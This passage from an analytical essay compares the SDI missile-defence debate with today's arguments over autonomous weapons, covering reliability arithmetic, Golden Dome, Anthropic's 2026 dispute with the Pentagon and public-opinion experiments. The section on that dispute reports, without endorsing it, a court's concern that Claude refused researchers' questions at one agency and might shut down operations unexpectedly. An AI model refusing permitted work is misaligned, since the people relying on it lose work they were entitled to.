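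This design was also supposed to make testing easier. The panel conceded that "short of a war, there can never be a full-scale test" of the defence, but pointed out that nobody had tested a full nuclear attack either, and generals still trusted their missiles. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can expect about 80 hits from 100 missiles, because one missile's malfunction does not normally cause another's. If the battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole defence would perform.

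That inference depends on whether the groups would fail independently. They would probably run copies of the same software, so one trick could defeat many of them at once. Moore calculated how much this matters for a system of 100 platforms. If something that defeats one platform has a 70% chance of defeating each of the others, there is only about an even chance that 30 or more of the 100 will respond correctly. If that figure is 90%, there is only about an even chance that ten or more will. Moore admitted that he had no idea how likely such shared failures were. He could not find out by testing in peacetime, because the enemy would save its best tricks for the war.

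Charles Seitz, a member of the panel, defended this approach against Parnas in a debate at MIT in 1985. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate to engineering students, summarises Parnas's argument as "We can't test it" and Seitz's reply as "We can build it". Bowyer judges that Seitz never refuted Parnas. That seems right by Parnas's chosen standard, which was to trust the system as one trusts a car to start when one turns the key. But Parnas had also started from the call in Reagan's speech to make nuclear weapons obsolete, while Seitz had started from a more modest sentence about a research programme to begin to eliminate the threat.

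Some members of the panel wanted to lower the standard much further. The computer scientist Jim Horning spent a day with them in August 1985 and recorded their remarks, warning that he might have misremembered some. He had assumed that the software would need to be exceptionally reliable, but they thought they could make the problem easier by requiring less reliability. One argument he heard was that "the system doesn't have to actually work, just be a credible deterrent". Horning himself would not say that the software was impossible, because that depended on how much people demanded of it.

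### What a 95% defence would achieve

If an enemy launched 1,000 warheads and the defence stopped 95% of them, which would be a remarkable feat of engineering, 50 would still get through. If those were aimed at cities, they could kill tens of millions of people, and the defence would have failed by Reagan's standard. In *Technical Aspects of Ballistic Missile Defense* (1999), Garwin observed that even a few nuclear warheads could kill millions.

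Now suppose that the enemy wants to destroy America's missiles before they are launched. He aims two warheads at each of 500 silos, and each warhead that arrives has an 80% chance of destroying its silo. Without a defence, the chance that both warheads fail and the silo survives is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 20 silos are left. With the defence, each warhead has only a 5% chance of arriving, and so a 4% chance of destroying the silo. The silo's chance of surviving both is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so the first strike fails, leaving about 461 silos.

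| Share of warheads stopped | Warheads that get through | Silos left out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 |
| 30% | 700 | 97 |
| 50% | 500 | 180 |
| 95% | 50 | 461 |
| 99% | 10 | 492 |

The figures are invented and assume that interceptors pick warheads at random, but they show why the same defence can be judged so differently depending on whether it is meant to protect cities or missile silos. A defence that stops 30% of warheads is useless to a city's inhabitants, yet it leaves nearly five times as many silos standing. An attacker also would not know in advance which silos would survive. Even at 99%, ten warheads reach their targets, so a government that had promised to protect its people would not have fully kept that promise.

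Planners hoped to reach the high figures with several layers of defence. If three layers each stop 80% of the warheads that reach them, eight in 1,000 get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). This again assumes that the layers fail independently. If one kind of decoy defeats two of the layers, 200 in 1,000 get through.

### How the goal shrank

The official goal of SDI changed quite early. In January 1985, 22 months after Reagan said he hoped to end the reliance on retaliation, a White House pamphlet gave the purpose as "strengthening deterrence". The Eastport panel expected early deployments to fall short of "near-perfect" but to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later reportedly set a goal for the first phase of stopping only about 30% of the warheads in an initial Soviet attack.

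The smaller goal was much easier to reach, but it was harder to show that the country needed it. American submarines already carried thousands of warheads that an attack on silos could not destroy, so a Soviet leader had good reason to doubt a first strike even without SDI. Supporters could reply that submarines might become easier to find, but they were then defending SDI as insurance and had to compare its cost with that of other safeguards, such as more submarines.

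Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in a speech in February 1985 that a new defence should pass two tests. First, it had to be survivable, because a defence that the enemy could easily destroy would tempt him to strike it first. Second, it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence must cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. If it cost more, the Soviets would keep building missiles.

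Suppose an extra Soviet warhead costs $10 million and an American interceptor costs $3 million and works 80% of the time. Two interceptors give a 96% chance of stopping the warhead, for $6 million, so the defence passes Nitze's test. But if the Soviets add ten cheap balloons that nobody can tell from the warhead, the Americans must fire two interceptors at each of 11 objects, for $66 million. The defence then fails the test by a wide margin, even though every interceptor works as well as before.

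Most weapons in orbit would also be out of range when an attack came. The Eastport panel calculated that a satellite with a range of 2,000 km covers about 2.5% of the Earth. If the Soviets launched all their missiles from one place, only 2.5% of the weapons could reach them in the boost phase, so the United States would have to orbit 40 more weapons to bring one more within range. Even if the launch sites were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 km, only a tenth of the weapons could reach the missiles.

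Nitze's tests were useful because they connected whether a missile defence could work with whether it was needed. A defence might work as promised and still leave both countries with more weapons and less money. Critics could therefore argue against SDI without proving that it would fail, and supporters had a standard that the administration had adopted.

Two large studies then weakened the optimistic case. In 1987 the American Physical Society published a review of lasers and particle beams by a group that included scientists from the weapons laboratories. The group concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. Some of the lasers needed to be at least 100 times more powerful. These findings did not rule the weapons out, but they showed that nobody could responsibly decide to build them soon.

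In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*. It judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. This supported Parnas's fears, but the report did not adopt his conclusion. A large chance of failure is unacceptable in a system meant to replace nuclear deterrence, but less damaging if the aim is only to make an attacker hesitate.

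The Soviet Union collapsed before SDI could produce a working defence. In 1991 George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping at most about 200 warheads, launched by accident or in a small attack. Les Aspin, Bill Clinton's defence secretary, ended the programme in 1993, after it had spent about $30 billion. The computer scientist Jon Jacky, who had written against SDI in The Atlantic in June 1985, notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023) that it was never built.

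Bowyer mentions supporters' later argument that SDI also helped to win the Cold War, whether or not it could have worked, because the Soviet Union exhausted itself trying to respond. Historians dispute how much SDI contributed to the Soviet collapse. The argument also relies on the critics' claim that an unproven defence would provoke a rival into spending more, which supporters regard as a benefit because the Soviet Union went bankrupt.

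### From rogue states to Golden Dome

By 2000 the expected attacker was a "rogue state" such as North Korea. The Clinton administration was developing a system to stop four or five warheads, or at most a few tens, as Garwin explained in *The Wrong Plan* (2000). Bowyer found that students who accepted Parnas's argument about SDI often thought this smaller system feasible. Those views look inconsistent, but he suggests that the students were imagining a large margin of safety. Building far more defence than necessary would be impossible against tens of thousands of warheads but might be possible against five.

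A margin of safety helps against random failures but much less against decoys. Bowyer describes a dispute over software that the contractor TRW had written to tell warheads from decoys. A whistle-blower, Nira Schwartz, alleged that it performed far worse than the company claimed. A review team found that the software worked properly, provided that the Pentagon had correct information about the enemy's warheads and decoys, a condition Parnas had warned about in 1985.

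In early tests over 15 years, six of 20 attempts to destroy a target by hitting it directly succeeded, according to an assessment that Bowyer quotes. None of the tests used a realistic battle-management system or a target that tried to evade the interceptor. Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's defence secretary, was willing to deploy some defences before testing was complete. He argued that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice. Horning heard the same argument for a doubtful weapon in 1985. It could be right, but only while the adversary is unsure whether the system works, and published test results reduce that uncertainty.

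The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 and began to install interceptors in Alaska and California two years later. There are now 44. By the end of 2023, interceptors of this type had hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 tests. If each has a 55% chance of hitting and the shots fail independently, four fired at the same warhead have a 96% chance of at least one hit. At that rate, there are enough interceptors for 11 warheads. That might be enough to stop a small North Korean attack, if none are wasted on decoys. The system would make almost no difference against Russia, which has well over a thousand warheads on long-range missiles.

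Another American Physical Society group asked in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, published in March 2025, whether the United States could expect a reliable defence against even North Korea within 15 years. The group found that few of the main problems had been solved. One that remained was telling decoys from warheads in space, which Garwin and Bethe had described 57 years earlier. Destroying the missiles during the boost phase would avoid the decoys, but the group estimated that trying to stop ten modern North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit.

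That is 1,600 interceptors for each missile, whereas the Eastport panel's figures imply 40 weapons in orbit for each one in range. Much of the difference is due to range. The area a satellite can cover is proportional to the square of the distance its interceptor can travel. An interceptor that has time to fly only 500 km, a quarter of what the panel assumed, covers a sixteenth of the area, so about 640 are needed to keep one in range. The defender also needs time to decide and may want to fire more than one shot, both of which raise the number further.

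Donald Trump had by then ordered a much larger defence. His executive order of January 2025 called for a shield against "any foreign aerial attack", including interceptors in space. It also promised to guarantee America's ability to retaliate, which would be largely unnecessary if the shield worked. In May 2025 he announced that the system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion, be ready in about three years and stop very nearly everything. He said it would finish the job Reagan had started.

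Independent estimates suggest that the price depends almost entirely on what the system is supposed to do. In the same month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a constellation of space-based interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would alone cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculated in September 2025 that a complete system could cost from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion. The cheapest version would modestly improve existing defences, and even the most expensive could not be guaranteed to stop every missile.

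Congress provided about $24 billion in July 2025, and that November the Space Force awarded its first small contracts for prototype orbital interceptors. Cheaper rockets and mass-produced satellites have improved the economics since Nitze's day, which is the best argument for trying again, but attackers benefit from cheaper technology too. In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China, two of the likely attackers, objected on grounds of necessity and called the plan "deeply destabilizing", although nobody had yet built any part of it that could threaten their missiles.

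## What missile defence shows about arguing from unreliability

The critics of SDI were largely right that it could not do what Reagan asked of it. The United States still spent about $30 billion on the programme, and later presidents revived the idea. Showing that a weapon is unreliable may therefore do little to stop a government from pursuing it. Critics of autonomous weapons have to decide how much to rely on this kind of argument.

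### How doubts become research budgets

Lucy Suchman has watched officials respond to technical doubts since the early 1980s, when she helped organise Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed automating the control of nuclear weapons. She told Hendrix in 2021 that supporters of military AI treat its limits, when people point them out, as a reason to invest more. Her example was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official American body that Eric Schmidt chaired. Several of its members were current or former heads of technology companies, and she thought they had an interest in the extra spending they recommended.

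Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985) reproduces points from the minutes of the SDI panel that David Parnas had left. The minutes similarly describe SDI's critics as an unpaid "red team", people who look for weak points in a plan so that its owners can fix them. Jim Horning, who visited the panel the next day, was surprised by how firmly its members believed that such a large budget could overcome any technical problem. He told them that software research was short of first-rate people, and that a large influx of money would slow it down by turning researchers into administrators. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that human programmers could not write the software, so artificial intelligence would write it and would have to debug it too.

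Martin Moore, the rocket-safety programmer, thanked Parnas for the invaluable service of publicising the problem, which he said software engineers now had to solve. He expected some system to be given life-and-death authority over the whole planet sooner or later, whatever happened to SDI, so he argued that if good engineers stayed away, worse ones would do the work.

Critics whose only worry is that drones will mistake farmers for fighters should be glad if more research prevents this. But the research is a setback for critics who think autonomous weapons would be wrong or dangerous even if they worked, because their complaints about unreliability have helped their opponents to improve the weapons.

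### Objections that expire

An objection about performance stops applying once the machine performs well enough, and some critics have weakened the objection further by predicting when that would be. When Stuart Russell was preparing his 2015 talk to the CCW, Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was probably achievable already.

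A long forecast also gives governments an excuse to wait. The Russian ambassador who dismissed Russell's scenario in 2017 argued against discussing the weapons because they were 25 or 30 years away, nearly the same forecast the campaigners had made.

The broader a critic's claim about unreliability, the more easily improvements in the technology can refute it. A drone that reliably finds tanks disproves the claim that machines cannot recognise targets, but not the objection that no tested machine can recognise a man who is trying to surrender.

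### The charge of insincerity

Part of John McCarthy's complaint in 1985 was that newspapers treated the computer scientists who opposed SDI as speaking for computer science. He thought the scientists had exaggerated what their subject could prove to help a cause they "support for other reasons". He later added that the activists against SDI were mainly the people who had opposed every other defence programme, which suggested to him that there was nothing special about the software.

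The charge has no bearing on whether the software works, because critics who oppose defence spending and hope that a weapon will fail can still be right that it will. McCarthy had a preference too, since he wrote that he hoped SDI could be made to work. Peter Karp replied on a Stanford bulletin board that it would be amusing if McCarthy told the press so.

Karp also explained that the public needed the critics' opinion because nobody could prove that the SDI programs were impossible or knew how to prove such complex programs correct. People therefore had to ask experienced programmers how likely success was, and Karp admitted that the answer would be subjective.

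Suspicion of bias does the most damage to arguments that rest on an expert's judgement. Readers have to trust a judgement based on experience, so it is reasonable for them to ask what the expert wants. Her motives hardly matter when she offers a calculation, such as one showing that foil balloons follow the same path through space as warheads, because a hostile reader can repeat it. Critics who say that no machine will ever understand a battlefield are asking readers to trust their judgement.

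Parnas and Hans Bethe were harder to dismiss because they conceded points to the other side. Parnas said he had no general objection to defence work, and Bethe accepted that interceptors could protect missile silos. A critic of autonomous weapons could similarly say which test results would change her mind and which objections she would still have afterwards. *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report, openly argued both that robots would confuse civilians with fighters and that they lacked compassion. But an engineer could fairly ask why he should spend years improving robots' ability to tell civilians from fighters if Human Rights Watch would still seek a ban because robots lack compassion.

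### Russell's complaint about accuracy

In February 2013, Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell to ask for his support. The letter described a hypothetical case of killer robots accidentally attacking children playing with toy guns. Russell has come to think that this focus on accidents was "a strategic mistake".

American and British diplomats answer the unreliability objection by saying that identifying targets automatically will make attacks more accurate. Russell thinks this was probably not possible in 2015 but accepts that the technology has advanced since. He objects that the diplomats assume armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use remotely piloted drones. If more groups use them, more often and against different people, civilian deaths could rise even though each weapon is more accurate.

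Russell also thinks that arguing about accuracy distracts people from what the weapons would do to warfare and the balance of power. In his account of the Kargu drones in Libya, the problem was that someone deliberately sent them after fighters in full retreat, not that they hit civilians by accident. Better target recognition would not have protected those fighters. Russell says the attack broke the rule of military necessity, but many lawyers would disagree, because retreating soldiers who have not surrendered usually remain lawful targets.

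Russell's advice has drawbacks. By his own account, the fear of accidental attacks was one of the main concerns that led the CCW to take up the subject in 2014. A critic who leads with swarms that can kill a million people also has to convince her audience that the weapons will work extremely well. She will sound inconsistent if she then says they cannot tell a soldier from a farmer.

Bethe and his colleagues dealt with this difficulty in 1984 by arguing that the defence would probably let some missiles through, and that it would provoke the Soviet Union whether or not it did. Critics of autonomous weapons can also make both kinds of argument, if they say each time whether they are assuming that the weapon works.

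### What technical objections do well

In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons under Joe Biden, says that nobody wants weapons to work more than armed forces do, because soldiers' lives depend on them. This suggests that evidence of unreliability can persuade people who share none of the critics' moral views. An officer who finds talk of human dignity vague will still want to know whether a drone might attack his own trucks.

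Some people in the arms business do respond to moral arguments. Russell mentions Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, who said in 2016 that delegating decisions to kill was "fundamentally wrong". In 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. Russell still doubted that such feelings would be enough.

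Horowitz's point is also stronger for some errors than for others, because an army's own interest in reliability protects its soldiers better than it protects civilians. A drone that attacks friendly troops is a serious problem for the general who bought it, but one that destroys a foreign farmer's tractor may cause him very little trouble, especially if nobody investigates.

Some technical claims are also more durable than others. In a message to Peter Neumann, who ran the email digest, Parnas wrote that he was arguing "a much weaker and safer position" than impossibility. He argued that nobody could know that a program like SDI's was free of serious errors, and he gave two reasons. One was that there is no short mathematical description of what such a program does. The other was that nobody could be sure the specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do, was correct.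 A program might follow its specification perfectly and still fail because whoever wrote the specification had not thought of some Soviet trick.

Faster computers do not remove either difficulty, and machine learning may make them worse. Developers often train a system on examples instead of writing a full specification, and they may not know what the examples leave out. Parnas's claim has lasted for over forty years partly because nobody can stage a full nuclear attack to test a missile defence.

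The durable claim, however, shows only that a weapon's owner should not stake too much on its success, not that the weapon will fail. That was enough of an objection to SDI, because Reagan wanted to stake the country's survival on it, but an army that sends one drone after one truck is staking far less.

### Three weapons for one target

SDI had to work almost perfectly the first time anyone used it, but an autonomous weapon that works 80% of the time may be good enough, as Russell says. If three are sent at one target and fail independently, at least one will succeed 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). A failure rate of 0.8% would matter little to a commander attacking tanks, but a missile defence that let through eight warheads in 1,000 could lose several cities.

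The three weapons may not fail independently, because they probably run the same software. Suppose that in 10% of attacks the enemy uses a camouflage net that defeats all three. If each weapon still fails 20% of the time overall, it must fail in one ninth of the attacks without the net. The chance that at least one weapon works is then 0.9 × (1 − (1/9)³), or about 89.9%.

| Attacks in which a shared flaw stops every weapon | At least one of three works | At least one of ten works |
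|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Sending more weapons compensates well for faulty motors and gusts of wind, but it doesn't help against a trick that fools the software. Even in the last row, the weapon still works 80% of the time, which is enough for many military purposes, so critics cannot reuse the argument that a missile defence is worthless unless it is nearly perfect.

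The risk to civilians near the target has to be calculated differently. Suppose that, of the 20% of weapons that fail, 15% crash harmlessly and 5% destroy a civilian vehicle, with all three figures being shares of the weapons launched. If the weapons fail independently, sending three instead of one raises the army's chance of destroying the tank from 80% to 99.2%, but it also raises the chance that at least one destroys a civilian vehicle from 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). If the three share the flaw that causes the mistake, the chance of hitting civilians stays close to 5%, but all three may strike them at once.

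The figures are invented, but they illustrate two meanings of "working". A general may be right that 80% is plenty for destroying tanks, and a lawyer may also be right that it is unacceptable under the rule of distinction. If a critic says only that the weapon is unreliable, the general can reply that it is reliable enough by his own measure of success.

### Trying the weapons in war

An army can debug small drones by using them, which nobody could have done with SDI's software. It can lose 100 drones, study the recordings and change the software before launching the next 100. This is the biggest difference between the two debates, and it favours the defenders of autonomous weapons.

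But combat is a poor test of whether a weapon spares civilians. A recording may show that a drone hit the truck it was following, but not who was inside. And by the time anyone can learn from a mistake, people have already died from it.

Experience with a few drones may also reveal little about a large swarm. Horning told the SDI panel that each tenfold increase in a program's size brought new problems, so success with a million lines of code could not guarantee success with ten million. If the number of machines has a similar effect, an army could use single drones for years without learning how 10,000 would behave against an enemy's swarm. It could not rehearse that battle realistically without the enemy's swarm taking part. Parnas's argument therefore applies quite well to opposing swarms in a crisis, but poorly to a single drone hunting a truck.

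Unlike SDI, autonomous weapons already exist. Richard Lipton, a member of the SDI panel, complained that critics were calling its proposal impossible before the panel knew what it would propose. That complaint does not apply to Phalanx or the Harpy. Horowitz says that about 40 armed forces have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, so a general claim that such weapons cannot work is false. But critics can ask governments for the records of particular weapons, which they could not do with SDI.

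### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Parts of the American government already used Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved.

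On 26 February the company's chief executive explained its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said that he had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, and that it had not accepted. The offer fits the pattern Suchman describes, since Amodei proposed research as the answer to his own objection.

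The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of military contracts. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave separate reasons for the two exclusions. It said current models were too unreliable for the weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

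Anthropic's stated case against the weapons rests mainly on the reliability objection. Better software would not make the surveillance acceptable, but this reason for opposing the weapons would no longer apply if a later version of Claude made fewer mistakes than any soldier. Amodei confirmed this in an interview the same day, saying that Anthropic was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons" (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

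Amodei's second reason in the interview was that if one person or a small group controlled an army of 10 million drones, it would have to be clear who could say no. This worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on the weapons making errors, and it resembles Christof Heyns's point about soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. Amodei also called it a fundamental principle that military officers should make decisions about war and not hand them over completely to a machine. That sounds like an intrinsic objection, but he did not treat it as a permanent bar, and he said the country might need such a fleet if its adversaries had one.

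Others described his position differently. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) refers to the company's "ethical red lines", a phrase that fits its position on surveillance better than its position on weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that people were confusing moral objections with legitimate doubts about whether the weapons would work. He agreed that large language models such as Claude were not ready for this use, and doubted they would pass the Pentagon's own review. As far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked for such weapons, so the dispute was about what it might request later.

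The government responded partly by attacking Anthropic's motives. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the armed forces.

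None of this is evidence about how often Claude would choose the wrong target. But Amodei's statement did not include an error rate either, and he told CBS News that Anthropic was a good judge of what its models could do reliably. Outsiders had to trust him on this, much as the public had to trust the programmers who doubted SDI. Horowitz's agreement is more persuasive, because he accepts many autonomous weapons and still thinks this technology is unsuitable.

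The argument from unreliability also covers more uses of AI than Anthropic applies it to. In a commentary for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Khlaaf argues that models too unreliable for autonomous weapons are also too unreliable for software that recommends decisions to commanders, because people tend to trust what a computer tells them. She is right when an officer has ten seconds to confirm a target, but her argument is weaker when he has a day and other sources of information. Still, Anthropic was willing to supply Claude for military planning, so it needs to explain why human checks make the model safe enough for that use.

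The government then used the argument from unreliability against Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. Reuters reports that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Amodei calls a model reliable if it does not shoot the wrong person, while the Pentagon also requires that it not refuse an order.

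In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. On 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request. Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the rehearing. The judges have been considering whether the government acted lawfully, which they can decide without assessing how well Claude would choose targets.

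## Which objections move public opinion

Anthropic opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly because its models were too unreliable. If most people object for the same reason, public opposition may fade as the technology becomes more reliable.

Polls regularly find that majorities oppose lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) explains that the polling company Ipsos surveyed 26 countries in 2018. Ipsos polls have put opposition at about 61%. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", 53% said that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% said that they might malfunction. Experiments suggest that better machines would change many minds, although these poll answers suggest the opposite.

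In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups and give each group the same story except for one detail, such as how often the machine picks the wrong target. Random division makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ, the detail is probably the cause.

### Protecting troops and matching rivals

In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that active-duty troops opposed them most of all. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) built on her survey.

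Horowitz asked a similar question of a convenience sample of Americans, people who were easy to recruit and may not represent the country. Among respondents given no further information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among those told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

Carpenter (2016), in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, objected that Horowitz had tested only the advantages of autonomous weapons, and that opposition might have grown if he had described robots malfunctioning and slaughtering civilians. Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that he had told some respondents they were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out more negative descriptions because Carpenter had already shown that people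 started out opposed, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. This is a fair reason, but without those descriptions his experiment shows only that opposition can fall. In a real debate, campaigners would also describe the drawbacks.

The size of the shift is also unclear. Carpenter says that 50% of respondents remained strongly opposed after hearing about the weapons' advantages, which is more than the 48% who opposed the weapons without that information. The two figures probably come from different questions.

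Public support for military AI also depends on what rivals are doing. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 30% of respondents supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Horowitz said in a talk that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. His claim is too strong for the 2018 figures, since fewer than half of the respondents were in favour even if adversaries were developing such weapons.

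### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

The clearest test of the reliability objection is *Algorithmic Aversion?* by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024). In June 2022, they asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations mission against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander is about to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He can use a drone whose pilot chooses the target remotely, or one whose software chooses it. Either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents had to say which drone he should use.

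One group read nothing about how often each drone made such mistakes, and only 7% of them chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read that the risk was equal, or that it was modestly or much higher for the piloted drone. The researchers report the effects as odds ratios. The odds in the first group were 7 to 93, and reading that the risks were equal roughly doubled them, to 14 to 93, or about 13%. Continuing the same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table:

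| What respondents read | Odds compared with the row above | Chose the autonomous drone | Chose the piloted drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the risk | – | 7% | 93% |
| Both drones equally risky | 2.0 times | about 13% | about 87% |
| Piloted drone modestly riskier | 10.2 times | about 61% | about 39% |
| Piloted drone much riskier | 1.2 times | about 66% | about 34% |

A modest advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to turn a small minority into a majority. A larger advantage added little, and the increase was not statistically significant.

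The 87% in the second row does not prove an intrinsic objection, even though the machine was no worse than the pilot. Respondents had to pick one drone, so even a faint preference for a human pilot would decide the answer. The 39% and 34% are stronger evidence, because these people chose the pilot although he was more likely to kill civilians by mistake. Some of them presumably think that a human being should make the decision even at greater risk to civilians. Others may not have believed the figures.

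People also tend to assume that machines make more mistakes. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk themselves, the average guess was around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Fear of errors probably explains part of the initial 93%, though people who thought the two drones were equally risky still tended to prefer the piloted one.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a further experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the results. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, although support for autonomous weapons was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the earlier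 American result was probably not just a reaction to the word "insurgent".

### Responsibility and dignity

The 2022 experiment also tested the responsibility gap. One group read that the drones were equally risky and that military officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. That group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal.

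People may still care about responsibility. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but those people were no less likely to choose it. The sentence about officers may have been too weak a test, because it seems to have applied to the strike whichever drone was used. If so, it would have reassured people about both drones equally.

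Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did not vary dignity in their experiment, because they assumed that any killing by machine would involve the supposed indignity. Instead, they surveyed 836 of the original respondents again a month later and scored their concern for dignity. The questions included whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans" and whether a machine that executed prisoners by itself would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. Respondents with higher scores were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them seemed willing to set the concern aside when that drone was the more accurate option.

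In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human-controlled drone and by a computer-controlled one, though 41% thought that killing by computer was less ethical. Some respondents in the original experiment explained that killing should be "done by human hands", or that computers have no compassion. Their objection was much like Christof Heyns's, but they did not express it in terms of dignity.

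### Opposition in principle in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked whether this kind of objection affects what people think of military AI in general. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them early in 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. They measured principled opposition by agreement with three statements:

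- Machines should never decide about life and death without human control.
- Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
- Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

Respondents also rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular in every country.

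Principled opposition had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together. Its standardised coefficient, which makes answers on different scales comparable, was −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. For the fully autonomous system alone it was −0.17, but belief in the benefits of AI for society was still more strongly connected with support, at 0.74. People who were more willing to accept military force were also more favourable to military AI.

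People can consistently oppose killing by machine and accept software that reads satellite pictures. But one of the six uses was identifying targets for air strikes, which Lucy Suchman and others criticise for some of the same reasons as autonomous weapons. This use had an average rating of 4.92 in Germany and 4.67 in Britain, both above the middle of the scale. Campaigners cannot assume that people who are uneasy about "killer robots" will also be uneasy about software that only recommends whom to kill.

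People's views of the autonomous system did not fully follow the principle either. German respondents strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with an average of 6.17 out of 7. Yet they gave the system that kills without human intervention an average of 4.15, which is slightly favourable. One explanation is that the question called it a "defence system", and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have provoked more opposition. It is also easy to agree with a principle before anyone has mentioned its possible drawbacks. The average for the system also leaves out about a quarter of the German respondents, who did not rate it.

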